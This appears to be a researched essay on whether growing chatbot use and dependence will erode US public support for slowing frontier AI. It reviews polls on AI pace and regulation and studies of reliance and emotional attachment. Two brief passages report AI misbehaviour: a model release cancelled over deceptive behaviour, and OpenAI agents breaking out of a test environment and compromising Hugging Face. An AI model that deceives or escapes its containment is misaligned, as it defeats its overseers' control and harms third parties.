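# Whether Chatbot Dependence Will Erode Public Support for Slowing Frontier AI

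## The argument and the reply, step by step

A chatbot is a program that replies in ordinary language to whatever a person types or says. The best known is ChatGPT, which the American company OpenAI released in November 2022. Every chatbot runs on an AI model. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time, which take the most computing power to train, are called frontier models. A few companies build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

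Much of the dispute over slowing AI down depends on the difference between training, which means building a model, and inference, which means running the finished model to answer users. A company that stopped all its training tonight could still answer its users' questions tomorrow.

A slowdown is any policy meant to delay frontier models. A pause is a slowdown that temporarily stops some kind of development. Either can include a compute threshold, which limits the policy to models trained with more than a set number of arithmetic operations (FLOP).

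In 2023 Elon Musk, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and others signed an open letter that called on all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI did not sign, according to *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* in The Indian Express. By 2026 the labs' position had moved. In June Anthropic said the world should have "the option to slow or temporarily pause" frontier development, while OpenAI held that no single lab should settle the pace, The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. In July senior people at Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google DeepMind signed a joint statement asking government to help build the tools for a slowdown in case one became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). In September Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must slow the rate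 at which they improve their models. On 30 November Axios reported that Anthropic had delayed training (Avery Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei (2026) had disclosed the delay in a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which also proposed principles for legislation. The AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, counts five of them, including a speed limit on AI systems that improve themselves.

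### Why users come into it

Chatbot use has grown very fast. OpenAI claimed 100 million weekly ChatGPT users in November 2023 and more than 900 million in February 2026, according to a table in *OpenAI 称 ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. Engadget's live coverage, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026* (2026), reports that Altman put the figure at 1.2 billion at OpenAI's developer conference on 29 September 2026. By December, more than 100 million people were paying for ChatGPT, according to Mediasat's *ChatGPT tops 100 million paid users as OpenAI expands dots agents* (2026). These are all OpenAI's own counts, and a weekly user may have asked only one question.

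People also use ChatGPT for more things than they used to. Adam Fry, who leads its consumer product, said that early users mostly wanted help with writing and code, and that over the past year they had moved on to finance, health and looking up people and places (*OpenAI Says ChatGPT Search Volume Is Now About 20% Of Google's*, The Free Press Journal). Subscribers can now run "dots", always-on agents that watch a connected inbox or calendar and, with the user's permission, log in to websites and pay for things. OpenAI's description of frontier AI as "becoming part of everyday life" is promotional but probably fair. Someone who has given an agent access to their inbox has more to lose than someone who occasionally asks for a recipe.

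This leads to the idea that users will decide the political outcome. Politicians hesitate to cross a very large group with a daily stake in a technology, as they have with motorists.

### The five premises

Spelled out, the argument that users will sink a slowdown goes like this:

1. Very many people use chatbots.
2. Many of those users depend on them.
3. Users who depend on chatbots will see a slowdown as a loss to themselves.
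4. Seeing it as a loss will turn them against it.
5. They will act on that opposition politically.

Conclusion: as chatbot use spreads and deepens, public support for slowing frontier AI erodes.

Chatbot use is less widespread in the United States, home to most of the companies a slowdown would bind, than the figure of 1.2 billion users suggests. About half of US adults told Pew Research Center (2026) in February that they never use a chatbot, and most of those had no plans to start. Non-users are the majority among Americans aged 50 and over, who vote more reliably than the young.

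Dependence is harder to measure. It can mean functional reliance, where a person needs a chatbot to do work, study or daily tasks to their usual standard. It can also mean emotional attachment, where a person values a chatbot as a companion or confidant and would feel distress at losing it. Some products are designed for this, but the term "companion chatbot" covers any chatbot that people use for friendship, romance or emotional support. Pollsters more often ask how frequently people use AI, so much of the evidence concerns heavy users, and each survey defines "heavy" differently. Paying for a chatbot is a rough sign that it matters to someone. By OpenAI's figures, about one in twelve weekly users has a paid account, and employers pay for some of these.

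The last step, political action, depends on salience, which is how much an issue occupies people's thoughts and affects their votes. Support for a pause could fall in the polls even if the issue had little salience, because people can tell a pollster that a pause is a bad idea and never think about it again.

Some people drop out at each step, so the numbers shrink quickly. Suppose, for illustration, that half of adults use chatbots, a fifth of those users depend on them, half of the dependent users would feel a slowdown as a loss, and half of those would turn against it. That leaves 2.5% of adults, a shift within the margin of error of most polls. It could still matter if those people cared enough to vote on little else, so an advocate of the argument can concede that the group is small if its members are angry and organised.

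### Who has made the argument

Nobody of note seems to have set out all five steps in print. Parts of the argument are easy to find, and the closest to a full version is Mercatus Center's *The Big AI Risk We’re Not Talking About*, an essay from about 2023 by a self-described defender of AI. He thinks people are more likely to be domesticated by AI than killed by it. He compares AI to highways, which destroyed communities when they were built through neighbourhoods. Federal money is now available to remove the most damaging freeways, but removal is difficult because too many people depend on them. He expects that lawmakers will likewise be unable to "kill AI" because it is decentralised, does a great deal of good and has "too many powerful defenders, dependents and beneficiaries".

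That covers much of the question, but the essay is about abolishing AI, whereas most people who want a slowdown want the next model to come later. Its author also predicts what lawmakers will manage to do, and he offers no evidence on whether public opinion will change. Dependents are one of three groups he names, alongside defenders and beneficiaries, and a company with billions at stake can block a law without any support from users.

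Michael Dickens (2026), who wants a pause soon, argues in *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* that delay makes a pause harder. He expects AI that can do most jobs to be worth so much that the temptation to continue, and the lobbying, will be intense. He also expects clandestine research to be harder to catch once one person with a good model can do what used to take a team of PhDs. Neither argument depends on users' attachment to chatbots. Dickens thinks public opinion could instead help a pause, because people already dislike AI and, if it starts taking their jobs, may dislike it enough to outweigh the financial incentive to continue. A commenter on his post raised the effect of stock-market listings, which give a company shareholders who stand to lose from a pause. Anthropic went public in November, according to Mediasat.

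Opponents of a pause sometimes compare it to halting electricity in 1880. They point out that electricity was only one technology, but most later progress depended on it. They argue that people who call themselves pro-technology except on AI will find that position harder to hold as AI accounts for more of economic growth. This is a serious argument, but it is separate from the argument about dependence. Hardly anyone had electric light in 1880, so hardly anyone would have missed it. A halt would have deprived people of gains they would never have known about, so it would not have angered voters.

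Officials who resist a slowdown today rely on a different argument. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes the Trump administration's case: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." A government that believes this doesn't need chatbot users to persuade it against a pause, so public support could hold up and the slowdown still never come. A slowdown could also happen without public support, since Anthropic delayed its own training without waiting for a vote.

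### Two replies

One reply is that users would lose nothing. Under the 2023 letter, labs would have stopped training systems more powerful than GPT-4, and people could have kept using GPT-4 itself. Amodei asks for less. He told readers of his September essay that progress "will still seem fast", and The Indian Express quotes him saying that pacing "does not mean halting model training". Because customers would still have the product, Anthropic would also keep its revenue. The blog post *Anthropic self-improvement, pause* (2026) makes this point more cynically, describing it as convenient for Anthropic to propose a pause while billions of dollars are coming in, "revenue that would continue during a pause".

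If that is right, the highway comparison fails, because removing a freeway takes away a road people drive on every morning, while a slowdown is closer to postponing the next freeway and leaves the commute as it was. Pandemic lockdowns also differ from a slowdown. They disrupted almost everyone's day, and a backlash followed, but a halt to training runs would change nothing that most people could identify.

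This reply has weaknesses, though. The Mercatus essay assumes that any pause would fall on commercial and consumer AI alone, because no army or intelligence agency would observe it. If that is right, consumers would bear whatever burden it imposed. Users have also got used to frequent improvement, and some may see a missing upgrade as a loss. According to Engadget, the *Wall Street Journal* reported in late September that OpenAI had cancelled the release of its GPT-6.1 Astra model over deceptive behaviour. Nobody outside OpenAI had come to depend on that model, but people can resent not getting something they expected. The reply also holds only for slowdowns that leave inference alone, and whether they do depends on how each proposal is worded.

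The other reply accepts the loss but denies that it turns people into opponents of slowing AI. Chris Murphy, a Democratic senator, told Business Insider, in a remark Gizmodo repeated, "I use it, despite the fact that I think it's going to destroy us." Murphy is only one politician, but many people use AI without expecting it to do good. Frank Landymore's *Americans Have Turned Against AI in Incredible Numbers* cites Pew's findings that 49% of US adults use chatbots and 16% expect AI to have a positive impact on society. Even if all of the 16% use chatbots, that leaves 33 of the 49 points, so at least two thirds of chatbot users do not expect AI to do society good.

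People who think this way may back a slowdown for the same reason that drivers put up with speed limits. They accept the inconvenience because the limits apply to other drivers too.

This point has weaknesses too. People who doubt that AI will do good may not support a particular law, and the two thirds include people who expect mixed effects or have no view. It is also easy to worry about a technology when the worry doesn't require giving it up. The figures cover everyone who uses a chatbot, but the argument is about the smaller number who depend on one. Those people may feel quite differently from occasional users.

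The original argument depends on enough users noticing a loss and being unwilling to accept it for the sake of safety. Each reply disputes one of these conditions, and either would seriously weaken the argument if correct, so anyone defending it has to answer both.

### What counts as erosion

Support for a slowdown erodes, in the sense used here, when the share of the public backing it falls because more people use chatbots or because existing users use them more heavily. A fall caused by something else, such as voters' growing fear of China, would not be evidence for the argument about dependence.

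People often mistake a gap between users and non-users in a single poll for erosion of support. A poll's crosstabs, which break down results by group, might show that users support a pause less than non-users do. Chatbot use could have caused that difference, but it could equally be a selection effect, in which people who already liked AI took up chatbots first and sceptics stayed away.

Suppose 50 out of 100 people use chatbots, and 30 of the users (60%) and 40 of the non-users (80%) support a pause, so overall support is 70%. A poll at this point would give the same results whether or not using a chatbot changes people's minds. Then 25 of the non-users, 20 of them supporters, start using chatbots. If using a chatbot changes nobody's mind, support among users rises to 50 out of 75, about 67%, and overall support stays at 70%. If it instead makes newcomers as likely as existing users to support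 a pause, only 15 of the 25 still do, and overall support drops to 65%.

Steady poll numbers can also mislead. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and compromised Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. An event like that may raise support for a slowdown while growing chatbot use lowers it, and polls would show no change. Support would not have eroded by the definition above, but the mechanism would still be operating, and support would start to fall once the scare faded.

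On 3 April 2023, YouGov (2023) asked 20,810 US adults about a six-month pause on "some kinds of AI development", and 69% supported it. This is an early baseline, because OpenAI first claimed 100 million weekly users seven months later. Asking a comparable sample the same question now would show whether support has fallen. To find out whether chatbot use caused any fall, a pollster would have to follow the same people as they took up chatbots, or an experimenter would have to randomly assign some people to use chatbots and others to go without.

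## What public support for slowing AI consists of

The 69% support for a pause that YouGov measured in April 2023 is a less reliable baseline than it looks, because other polls that spring found lower support. Another YouGov poll tried three wordings and found between 58% and 61% in favour. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, then asked 2,444 US adults a more neutral version of the question. It said that "some" technology leaders had signed the open letter, where one of YouGov's versions had said more than 1,000, and it mentioned that other technology leaders disagreed. In that poll, 51% supported a pause and 25% opposed it.

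Public opinion can hardly have swung by 18 points in a few weeks, so most of that spread must come from differences in question wording and sampling. Differences that large could hide a real fall in support or make steady support look like a fall. For example, comparing YouGov's 69% from 2023 with a 64% result from 2026 would suggest a five-point fall that may not have happened.

Four different opinions are counted as support for slowing AI: that AI is moving too fast, that the government should regulate it more, that its development should slow down, and that its development should stop. A person can hold any one of these without the others, and chatbot use might weaken one without affecting the rest.

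### Four opinions that polls blur

The best recent measure of opinion about the pace of AI is a poll by AP-NORC, a polling centre that the Associated Press runs with NORC at the University of Chicago. AP-NORC interviewed 2,140 adults on 24–28 September 2026, from a panel that NORC recruits at random. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 64% said AI was developing "too fast", 27% "about right" and 8% "too slow". *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats thought AI was developing too quickly, compared with 54% of Republicans. An Economist/YouGov poll in May had put the share of all Americans who thought so at 71%, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026). Early in the year, six in ten voters told Fox News that AI was moving "too quickly",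 but according to *To AI or Not To AI?* (Bevan, 2026), the question was about the use of AI, not its development.

People who think AI is moving too fast do not necessarily support a particular remedy. Ron Theusch, a Minnesota truck driver who spoke to the Associated Press for its story on the September poll, is mainly afraid of losing his job to self-driving trucks "running up and down I-35". Delaying the next frontier model might do little for him, since a rule aimed at the largest general-purpose models might not cover the software in a truck. Others who think AI is moving too fast may be concerned about schools or data centres.

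Demand for regulation is higher still. When Quinnipiac University (2026) asked in March whether the government was "doing enough to regulate the use of AI", 74% said no. At about the same time, 65% told the Annenberg Public Policy Center that the government had done "too little". In May, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reported that nearly eight in ten registered voters in a Fox News poll called federal action on AI regulation extremely or very urgent.

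Much AI regulation has nothing to do with the speed of development. *Years of Polling Shows Overwhelming Voter Support for a Crackdown on AI* (2026), a compilation by the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, includes a poll in which 87% of voters wanted political advertisements to disclose their use of generative AI. Such a requirement would not delay frontier models. Safety standards are more relevant because they could cause delays. In June, the AI Policy Institute, also an advocacy group, asked 1,007 likely voters to choose between policies for advanced AI. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports that they preferred mandatory safety and security standards to every alternative offered. But standards delay a model only if its developer has trouble meeting them, so the policy these voters preferred could cause a long delay or none.

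Fewer pollsters have asked directly about slowing development. In a March 2026 Ipsos poll, 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down. In the same poll, 76% agreed that people need to keep up with AI's advance, so at least 42% agreed with both. A person can want slower progress and still feel obliged to adapt to it. Some people agree with almost any reasonable-sounding statement, so the 66% is probably a little high.

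Support also depends on the alternatives a poll offers. Rethink Priorities found 51% support for a pause in April 2023. Three months later, 72% of voters said they would rather slow AI development down, and only 8% would rather speed it up, according to Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023). Choosing slower over faster development is easier than endorsing a particular pause.

CBS News and YouGov polled 2,051 adults on 16–18 September 2026. Most respondents worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*. Both September polls came soon after the Hugging Face break-in and Amodei's call for a slower race, so they may have measured public worry near a peak.

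A pause falls somewhere between slowing and stopping. In the summer of 2025 the polling firm Verasight asked 1,509 adults about "a temporary pause" on systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports that 67% were in favour, 16% were opposed and 17% were not sure. The wording makes a pause easy to accept, since it describes the pause as temporary, proposed by "some experts" and ending once the regulations are in place. The question did not specify who would decide that the regulations were strong enough, or what would happen if Congress never passed any.

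The most detailed source on how many people want AI stopped altogether is a survey for the Future of Life Institute, the nonprofit that published the 2023 open letter. Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) surveyed 2,000 adults between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents first read a description of "expert-level" AI, meaning autonomous systems that perform as well as skilled human experts across a wide range of tasks, and later one of "superhuman" AI, which far exceeds the best human performance at virtually all cognitive tasks. Both descriptions mentioned that supporters expect benefits and critics warn of risks. Afterwards, 17% said nobody should ever develop expert-level AI, and 30% said the same of superhuman AI.

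Milder positions drew far more support. According to Public Citizen's summary, 73% supported "slow, heavily regulated" development and 64% supported an "immediate pause" until the technology is proven safe. Respondents rated each approach separately, so at least 37% backed both, although a developer cannot do both at once. Regulating AI like pharmaceuticals and regulating it like software were also among the three most popular approaches. Someone who approves of all of these is expressing caution but has not chosen a policy.

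Still, when respondents had to pick a single position on expert-level AI, a majority opposed carrying on as things are. Forty percent would halt development until it was shown to be safe and controllable, and 17% said it should never be developed. Only 5% wanted development "as quickly as possible". Respondents also saw benefits in the technology. In Bryson Gillette's results, 83% thought that curing diseases was a good reason to develop expert-level AI, a larger share than considered any of the risks a good reason not to.

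### Support when slowing has a cost

It is easy to say that AI should slow down when a poll mentions no downside, so some pollsters include a trade-off in the question. Gallup, working with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank concerned with American competitiveness, asked in 2025 whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant slower development. The Harris poll in Axios' *Americans to business* (2025) mentioned delayed breakthroughs, and the poll in Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development* mentioned staying ahead of countries like China. The polls in Change Research's *How Voters View AI Safety and Innovation* and Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* set strict regulation against innovation.

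| Poll | Cautious option | Share | Faster option | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gallup, 2025 | Maintain rules, even if development is slower | 80% | Develop as quickly as possible, even with fewer rules | 9% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | Careful approach to manage risks | about 80% | Rapid advancement to stay ahead of countries like China | about 20% |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Go slowly and get it right, even if breakthroughs are delayed | 77% | Go quickly, even with mistakes along the way | 23% |
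| Change Research, March 2025 | Strict rules, even if innovation slows | 62% | Fewer rules, even if AI risk increases | 20% |
| Rutgers, August 2026 | Strict regulation because of the risks | 59% | Minimal regulation to promote innovation | 25% |

Most people choose caution in every poll, but the size of the majority depends on how demanding the cautious option sounds. Close to 80% choose it when it means maintaining rules, being careful or getting things right the first time, and about 60% when it includes the word "strict". The Harris and Fox News polls also seem to have offered no "unsure" option, since the two answers add up to 100%, and that pushes undecided people to pick a side. The safer estimate of how many Americans would give something up for a slower pace is 60%.

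Even 60% may overstate support for caution, because most of these questions gave speed a downside too. Respondents who chose speed had to accept mistakes, weaker safety rules or more risk. An advertising campaign against a slowdown would not describe speed that way.

Officials who reject a pause talk mostly about China, and the polls suggest that this argument persuades some voters but not a majority. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* found that voters asked directly about the trade-off chose regulation even if the United States might lose its lead. In a 2024 poll, America's New Majority Project found that 66% of Americans preferred policies that limit rapid AI development. Support fell when respondents were told that China might become the world leader, but those who wanted rapid development remained a minority.

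Many people want both safety rules for AI and an American lead. Of Gallup's respondents, 80% chose safety rules over speed and 79% wanted the United States to be ahead, so at least 59% wanted both. Trump tells these voters that they can't have both, and it is hard to know which they would give up if they believed him. Other polls suggest they care more about keeping AI under control. In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and slightly fewer than half said the same of competing with China. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a similar figure, with 43% calling American leadership in AI extremely or very important.

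Support drops more sharply when people are asked to give up progress itself. *Proceed with Caution*, from the centre-left think tank Third Way, found voters willing to sacrifice some speed and innovation for safety but "not ready to freeze innovation entirely". That fits the CBS News result and suggests that a pause is easier to support when people picture it as a delay. Respondents to a survey by Fathom, an AI governance nonprofit, likewise wanted stronger oversight but were conflicted about how far it should go, according to Axios' *Americans want AI guardrails but resist key trade-offs, survey finds* (2026).

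### The cost the polls leave out

Slower innovation and a Chinese lead would hurt the country as a whole, but none of the polls described here asked people whether they would still support a slowdown if it meant losing the chatbot they use, or keeping it without any improvement.

The closest evidence on what people would give up to slow AI is an ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll from October 2026. It found that 57% of Americans said AI was bad for society, but 50% said it was good for them personally, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. The second figure roughly indicates how many people feel they have something to lose, but not what they would accept losing.

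This gap is serious because the argument about dependence is about personal loss. People who accept slower innovation for the nation may feel differently about losing the tool that drafts their reports. The majorities in the table therefore neither refute nor support the argument.

The pause questions also leave unclear what would happen to existing chatbots. Verasight's wording refers to developing systems that outperform humans, which a careful reader would take to mean future models, but it does not specify that current ones would keep running. Some respondents may have supported a pause even though they imagined losing ChatGPT, while others may have assumed that nothing in their own lives would change. The results count both groups as supporters, but only the first has considered and accepted the loss that is supposed to erode support.

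A poll experiment could settle much of this. A pollster would randomly split respondents into three groups and ask each about the same pause. The pollster would tell the first group nothing more, the second that today's chatbots would keep working but would not improve for two years, and the third that they would lose access to their chatbot. If support held up in the second group but collapsed in the third, dependence would threaten only slowdowns that switch products off. If support also fell in the second group, the argument that dependence erodes support would be much stronger, because even a pause that left every existing product running would be less popular.

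### How deep the support goes

Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that some survey answers about AI might be "pseudo-opinions", which people form only when they are asked the question. In its own survey, 72% of adults said they worried little or not at all about AI in daily life, and fewer than 10% worried a lot. Concern has probably grown since, as 63% of voters told Fox News in December 2025 that they were extremely or very worried about AI, though that question didn't ask specifically about daily life.

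Many people's answers to detailed questions suggest they have thought little about the subject. Only 17% were unsure when Verasight asked about a pause. But in Verasight's *Americans want better AI safety guardrails*, 56% said they weren't familiar enough with the situation to have an opinion on whom they trusted more to determine whether a model is safe. A real slowdown would raise many detailed questions like this, such as who tests the models and what counts as passing. Some of the 67% would be forming a view on them for the first time during the political fight, while lobbyists worked hard to influence them.

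People's answers to pollsters about AI can also have little to do with their behavior. RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* points out that most Americans consider US leadership in AI crucial, yet the chatbot from the Chinese company DeepSeek became the most downloaded app on both the Apple and Google stores after its release in January 2025. Probably few of the people who downloaded it meant to support China. This gap could help a slowdown, because people can also use a chatbot every day while telling pollsters that AI is moving too fast.

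Distrust of government is a bigger obstacle. According to Bevan, 63% of the voters in the early 2026 Fox News poll lacked confidence in the federal government's ability to "properly regulate AI technology". AP-NORC found in September that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI. When Fox News asked who should oversee AI, voters split between the tech industry (28%), state governments (26%), Congress (24%) and the president (11%). A bill to slow AI has to specify who would run the slowdown, which a poll question can leave out, and any choice will put off some of the people who liked the idea.

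However, distrust does not push people towards the companies. If the government and AI companies disagreed over safety, 49% of Verasight's respondents would want the government to have the final say, 16% would want the companies to, and the rest were unsure.

Party loyalty could change public support for slowing AI faster than chatbots do. In 2023 Rethink Priorities found that support for a pause did not differ by political identity. By September 2026 Democrats were 22 points more likely than Republicans to say that AI was developing too fast. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap may not be new. Trump has since called warnings about AI a "hoax", and his voters may come to agree with him, which would lower support for reasons unrelated to chatbot dependence.

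Opposition to slowing AI looks shallower than support for it. In Verasight's 2025 poll, 36% strongly favoured a pause, while about 5% strongly opposed one. Feelings about AI itself are similarly lopsided. In the October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, 17% called it extremely bad for society and 2% extremely good. If chatbots are creating a large bloc of people who would fight a slowdown, that bloc does not yet appear in the national figures.

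## What dependence on a chatbot means and how common it is

The bloc may be missing because few people depend on a chatbot strongly enough to fight for it. The argument's second premise, that many users depend on chatbots, is probably true of one kind of dependence and false of another. The word "dependence" covers at least four conditions, which differ in how common they are and in what they might lead a voter to do.

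### Four kinds of dependence

If a person's chatbot vanished overnight, a habitual user would be annoyed and go back to a search engine. Someone with functional reliance couldn't finish the week's work to the usual standard. Someone with an emotional attachment would grieve. A compulsive user, who has trouble stopping even when the use does harm, would be restless for a while and might later be relieved.

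Much chatbot use looks like habit rather than dependence. In *AI discourse is out of touch*, the journalist Jerusalem Demsas summarises a study of about 1.1 million ChatGPT messages sent between May 2024 and June 2025, in which 70% of use had nothing to do with work. People asked for practical guidance, looked things up and got help with their writing. Someone who asks ChatGPT for a cheap dinner recipe could easily find one elsewhere. Demsas also describes a study of users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, where translation was a common request and the alternatives may be worse. Someone in Pakistan who reads English documents through a chatbot may depend on it.

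A habit can also gradually become reliance. A student who drafts every essay with ChatGPT has a habit as long as she could do without it but would rather not. If after two years she can no longer plan an essay alone, or her teachers now mark against a standard that AI has raised, she relies on it. Her feelings are a poor guide to whether she has a habit or relies on the chatbot. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, reports emotional effects among people who very rarely used chatbots for companionship. One questionnaire it discusses includes the statement "I feel uneasy, anxious, or upset when I cannot use AI chatbots". A student could agree with that the night before a deadline without feeling any affection for the chatbot.

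A survey question about whether a job requires AI can't separate workers who use it only because of a rule from workers who couldn't do the job without it. Suppose an employer requires a claims handler to draft letters with an AI assistant. She may write good letters without it, and might be pleased if it vanished. But if the employer has also doubled the number of letters she must send each day, she can't meet the target without the assistant, so she depends on it.

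People can become emotionally attached to the same general-purpose AI assistants that others use for spreadsheets, as well as to companion apps. For the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), researchers at Elon University surveyed Americans who use general AI systems for social, emotional or personal purposes. One respondent, isolated by poor health, wrote, "I do rely on AI to fulfill my social needs." Kirk, Davidson and colleagues found in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) that most people in a 2025 British sample who sought company or emotional support from AI went to a general-purpose system such as ChatGPT. Counting only the customers of companion apps would therefore miss most attached users.

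An experiment with users of Replika, a companion app, helps separate attachment from reliance. Researchers asked them how disappointed they would be to lose their AI companion, and how much they would mourn it, compared with losing a favourite app, brand, game character, voice assistant, car or pet. According to *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), users did not expect to be noticeably more disappointed at losing the companion, but they expected to mourn it more than any other technology. They would mourn only a pet more. People are disappointed when they lose something useful, but attached users expect to feel something closer to bereavement. They may also feel obligations to the AI. *Understanding the Rising Human-AI Affective Bonding* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for measuring such bonds, lists guilt at neglecting the AI and a wish to comfort it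 among the signs of a bond.

Compulsive use is the hardest to recognise from outside, because it can look like diligence. A programmer may keep a chatbot open for nine hours because it speeds up the job, then stop easily on Friday evening, while someone else may use it for only forty minutes a night, but at two in the morning and after resolving not to. The usual markers are preoccupation, withdrawal symptoms, loss of control and use of the chatbot to change one's mood. Time spent is not one of them, although researchers often have little other evidence.

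### What the studies have measured

Pat Pataranutaporn and Mahari warned early about companion AI in *We need to prepare for 'addictive intelligence'*, reporting that sexual role-play was the second most popular use in a million ChatGPT logs. The later study that Demsas summarises covered a similar number of messages and found that the main uses were practical guidance, information and writing, so the earlier sample was probably unusual. Pataranutaporn then worked with OpenAI and MIT researchers on two linked studies, which remain the best-known work on the subject. But they date from early 2025, when ChatGPT had about 400 million weekly users, a third of today's number.

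Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations, looking for signs such as a user seeking comfort or calling the chatbot a friend. They focused on very heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode, defined as anyone who had ranked among its top 1,000 users by messages sent on at least one day. About 6,000 of these users held most of their conversations in English. Even in this group, most people rarely or never triggered most of the classifiers. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and for a handful of people the signs appeared in more than half of their conversations. The team also received 4,076 responses to a pop-up survey, in which only a minority of even the heaviest users considered ChatGPT a friend. Respondents chose to answer, so the survey may not represent users in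 general. The conversation data don't have that problem, and they suggest that most very heavy users are not emotionally attached to the chatbot.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the other study, a trial, in full. The researchers recruited 2,539 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days, and 981 finished. They randomly assigned each participant a text chatbot or one with a neutral or engaging voice, and told them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or anything at all. After a week, average emotional dependence was 1.45 on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 5. People who spent more time with the chatbot had higher scores for dependence and compulsive use at the end of the trial.

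The trial can't show whether time with a chatbot creates dependence. The researchers randomly assigned the type of chatbot and the topic but let participants decide how long to talk, so those already inclined to depend on it may have talked more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. The average participant used it for just over five minutes a day and the heaviest for about 28, so the trial provides little evidence about people who use one almost constantly.

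Kirk's team, from Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, ran a stronger test. They adjusted the internal workings of an open model from Meta to make versions ranging from cold and formal to warm and relationship-seeking. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. People with the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended, by about six points on a 100-point scale, and said they were more likely to seek AI companionship in future. They did not rate the warmer versions as more helpful. Sadness at parting rose over the month regardless of version, mostly in the final week, when people were about to lose daily access. When given the option, 44% chose to say goodbye at the end.

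In that trial, 23% of participants showed "signals of dependency formation", meaning that they wanted the AI more while liking it less. The researchers sorted people by the direction in which two ratings moved, so someone who reported slightly more sadness and slightly less enjoyment could count, and random variation in answers would also put some people in the group. The 23% is therefore not a measure of how many users are dependent. The comparison between versions is more informative. For every 23 people who got a warm version instead of a cold one, about one more fell into the dependency group, and when the conversations were also about emotional subjects, it was one in 11. The effect is modest, but it came from a few minutes of use a day, and the team also found that commercial models became steadily more relationship-seeking between 2023 and 2025.

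Research in 2026 has mostly refined how dependence is measured and has not estimated how many people are dependent. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), for instance, examined real chatbot conversations and found that those with stronger signs of reliance also had more potential to undermine the user's own judgement. Because this finding is about conversations, it cannot be converted into a number of people.

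### How many people depend on chatbots

Habitual users are the largest group. In Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a February survey of 5,119 US adults, 24% said they used a chatbot daily: 8% about once a day, 12% several times a day and 4% almost constantly.

The nearest figure for functional reliance comes from the Rutgers survey of July 2026, in which 31% of employed adults said their job required AI. About six in ten American adults have a job, so that is roughly 19% of all adults. This may be too high, because it includes people like the claims handler who could manage without AI, and because the sample came from an online panel, whose members probably use AI more than average. It could also be too low, because it leaves out students, as well as freelancers who can't keep up with their orders without a chatbot but aren't required to use one. In the same survey, 44%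 of employed adults used AI for work, which means that about seven in ten of those users say they have to, so much of the reliance at work exists because employers want it.

Estimates of emotional attachment vary widely with the definition. In the Elon survey, 27% of adult internet users counted as "AI companion users", a category that included anyone who had used AI to amuse themselves in the past six months. If they could no longer talk to AI about personal matters, 36% of this group said they would not miss it at all, 40% would miss it a bit and 24% would miss it a lot. Those who would miss it a lot, the answer closest to attachment, make up about 6% of adult internet users. Pew found that 10% of adults used chatbots for emotional support and 4% for companionship. In the British sample, 33% had turned to AI for company or emotional support in the past year, but only 4% did so daily. On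 the narrower definitions, attachment affects about one adult in twenty.

OpenAI's own figure is far lower. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites the company's finding that about 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI published the finding in October 2025 in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes changes it had made to the model. Platformer calculated that this was 1.2 million people at the time, and the same share of today's users would be 1.8 million. The Elon percentage is about forty times higher, mainly because the two measure different things. OpenAI looked for worrying signs in a single week's messages, and many people who would badly miss a chatbot never tell it so. The company also has an obvious interest in a low number, so its estimate is better read as a minimum that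 covers the most visible cases.

No national survey seems to have measured compulsive chatbot use. The 4% who use a chatbot almost constantly are not a good substitute, because that group includes programmers who use one for work and may exclude people who stay up until 2 a.m. talking to one.

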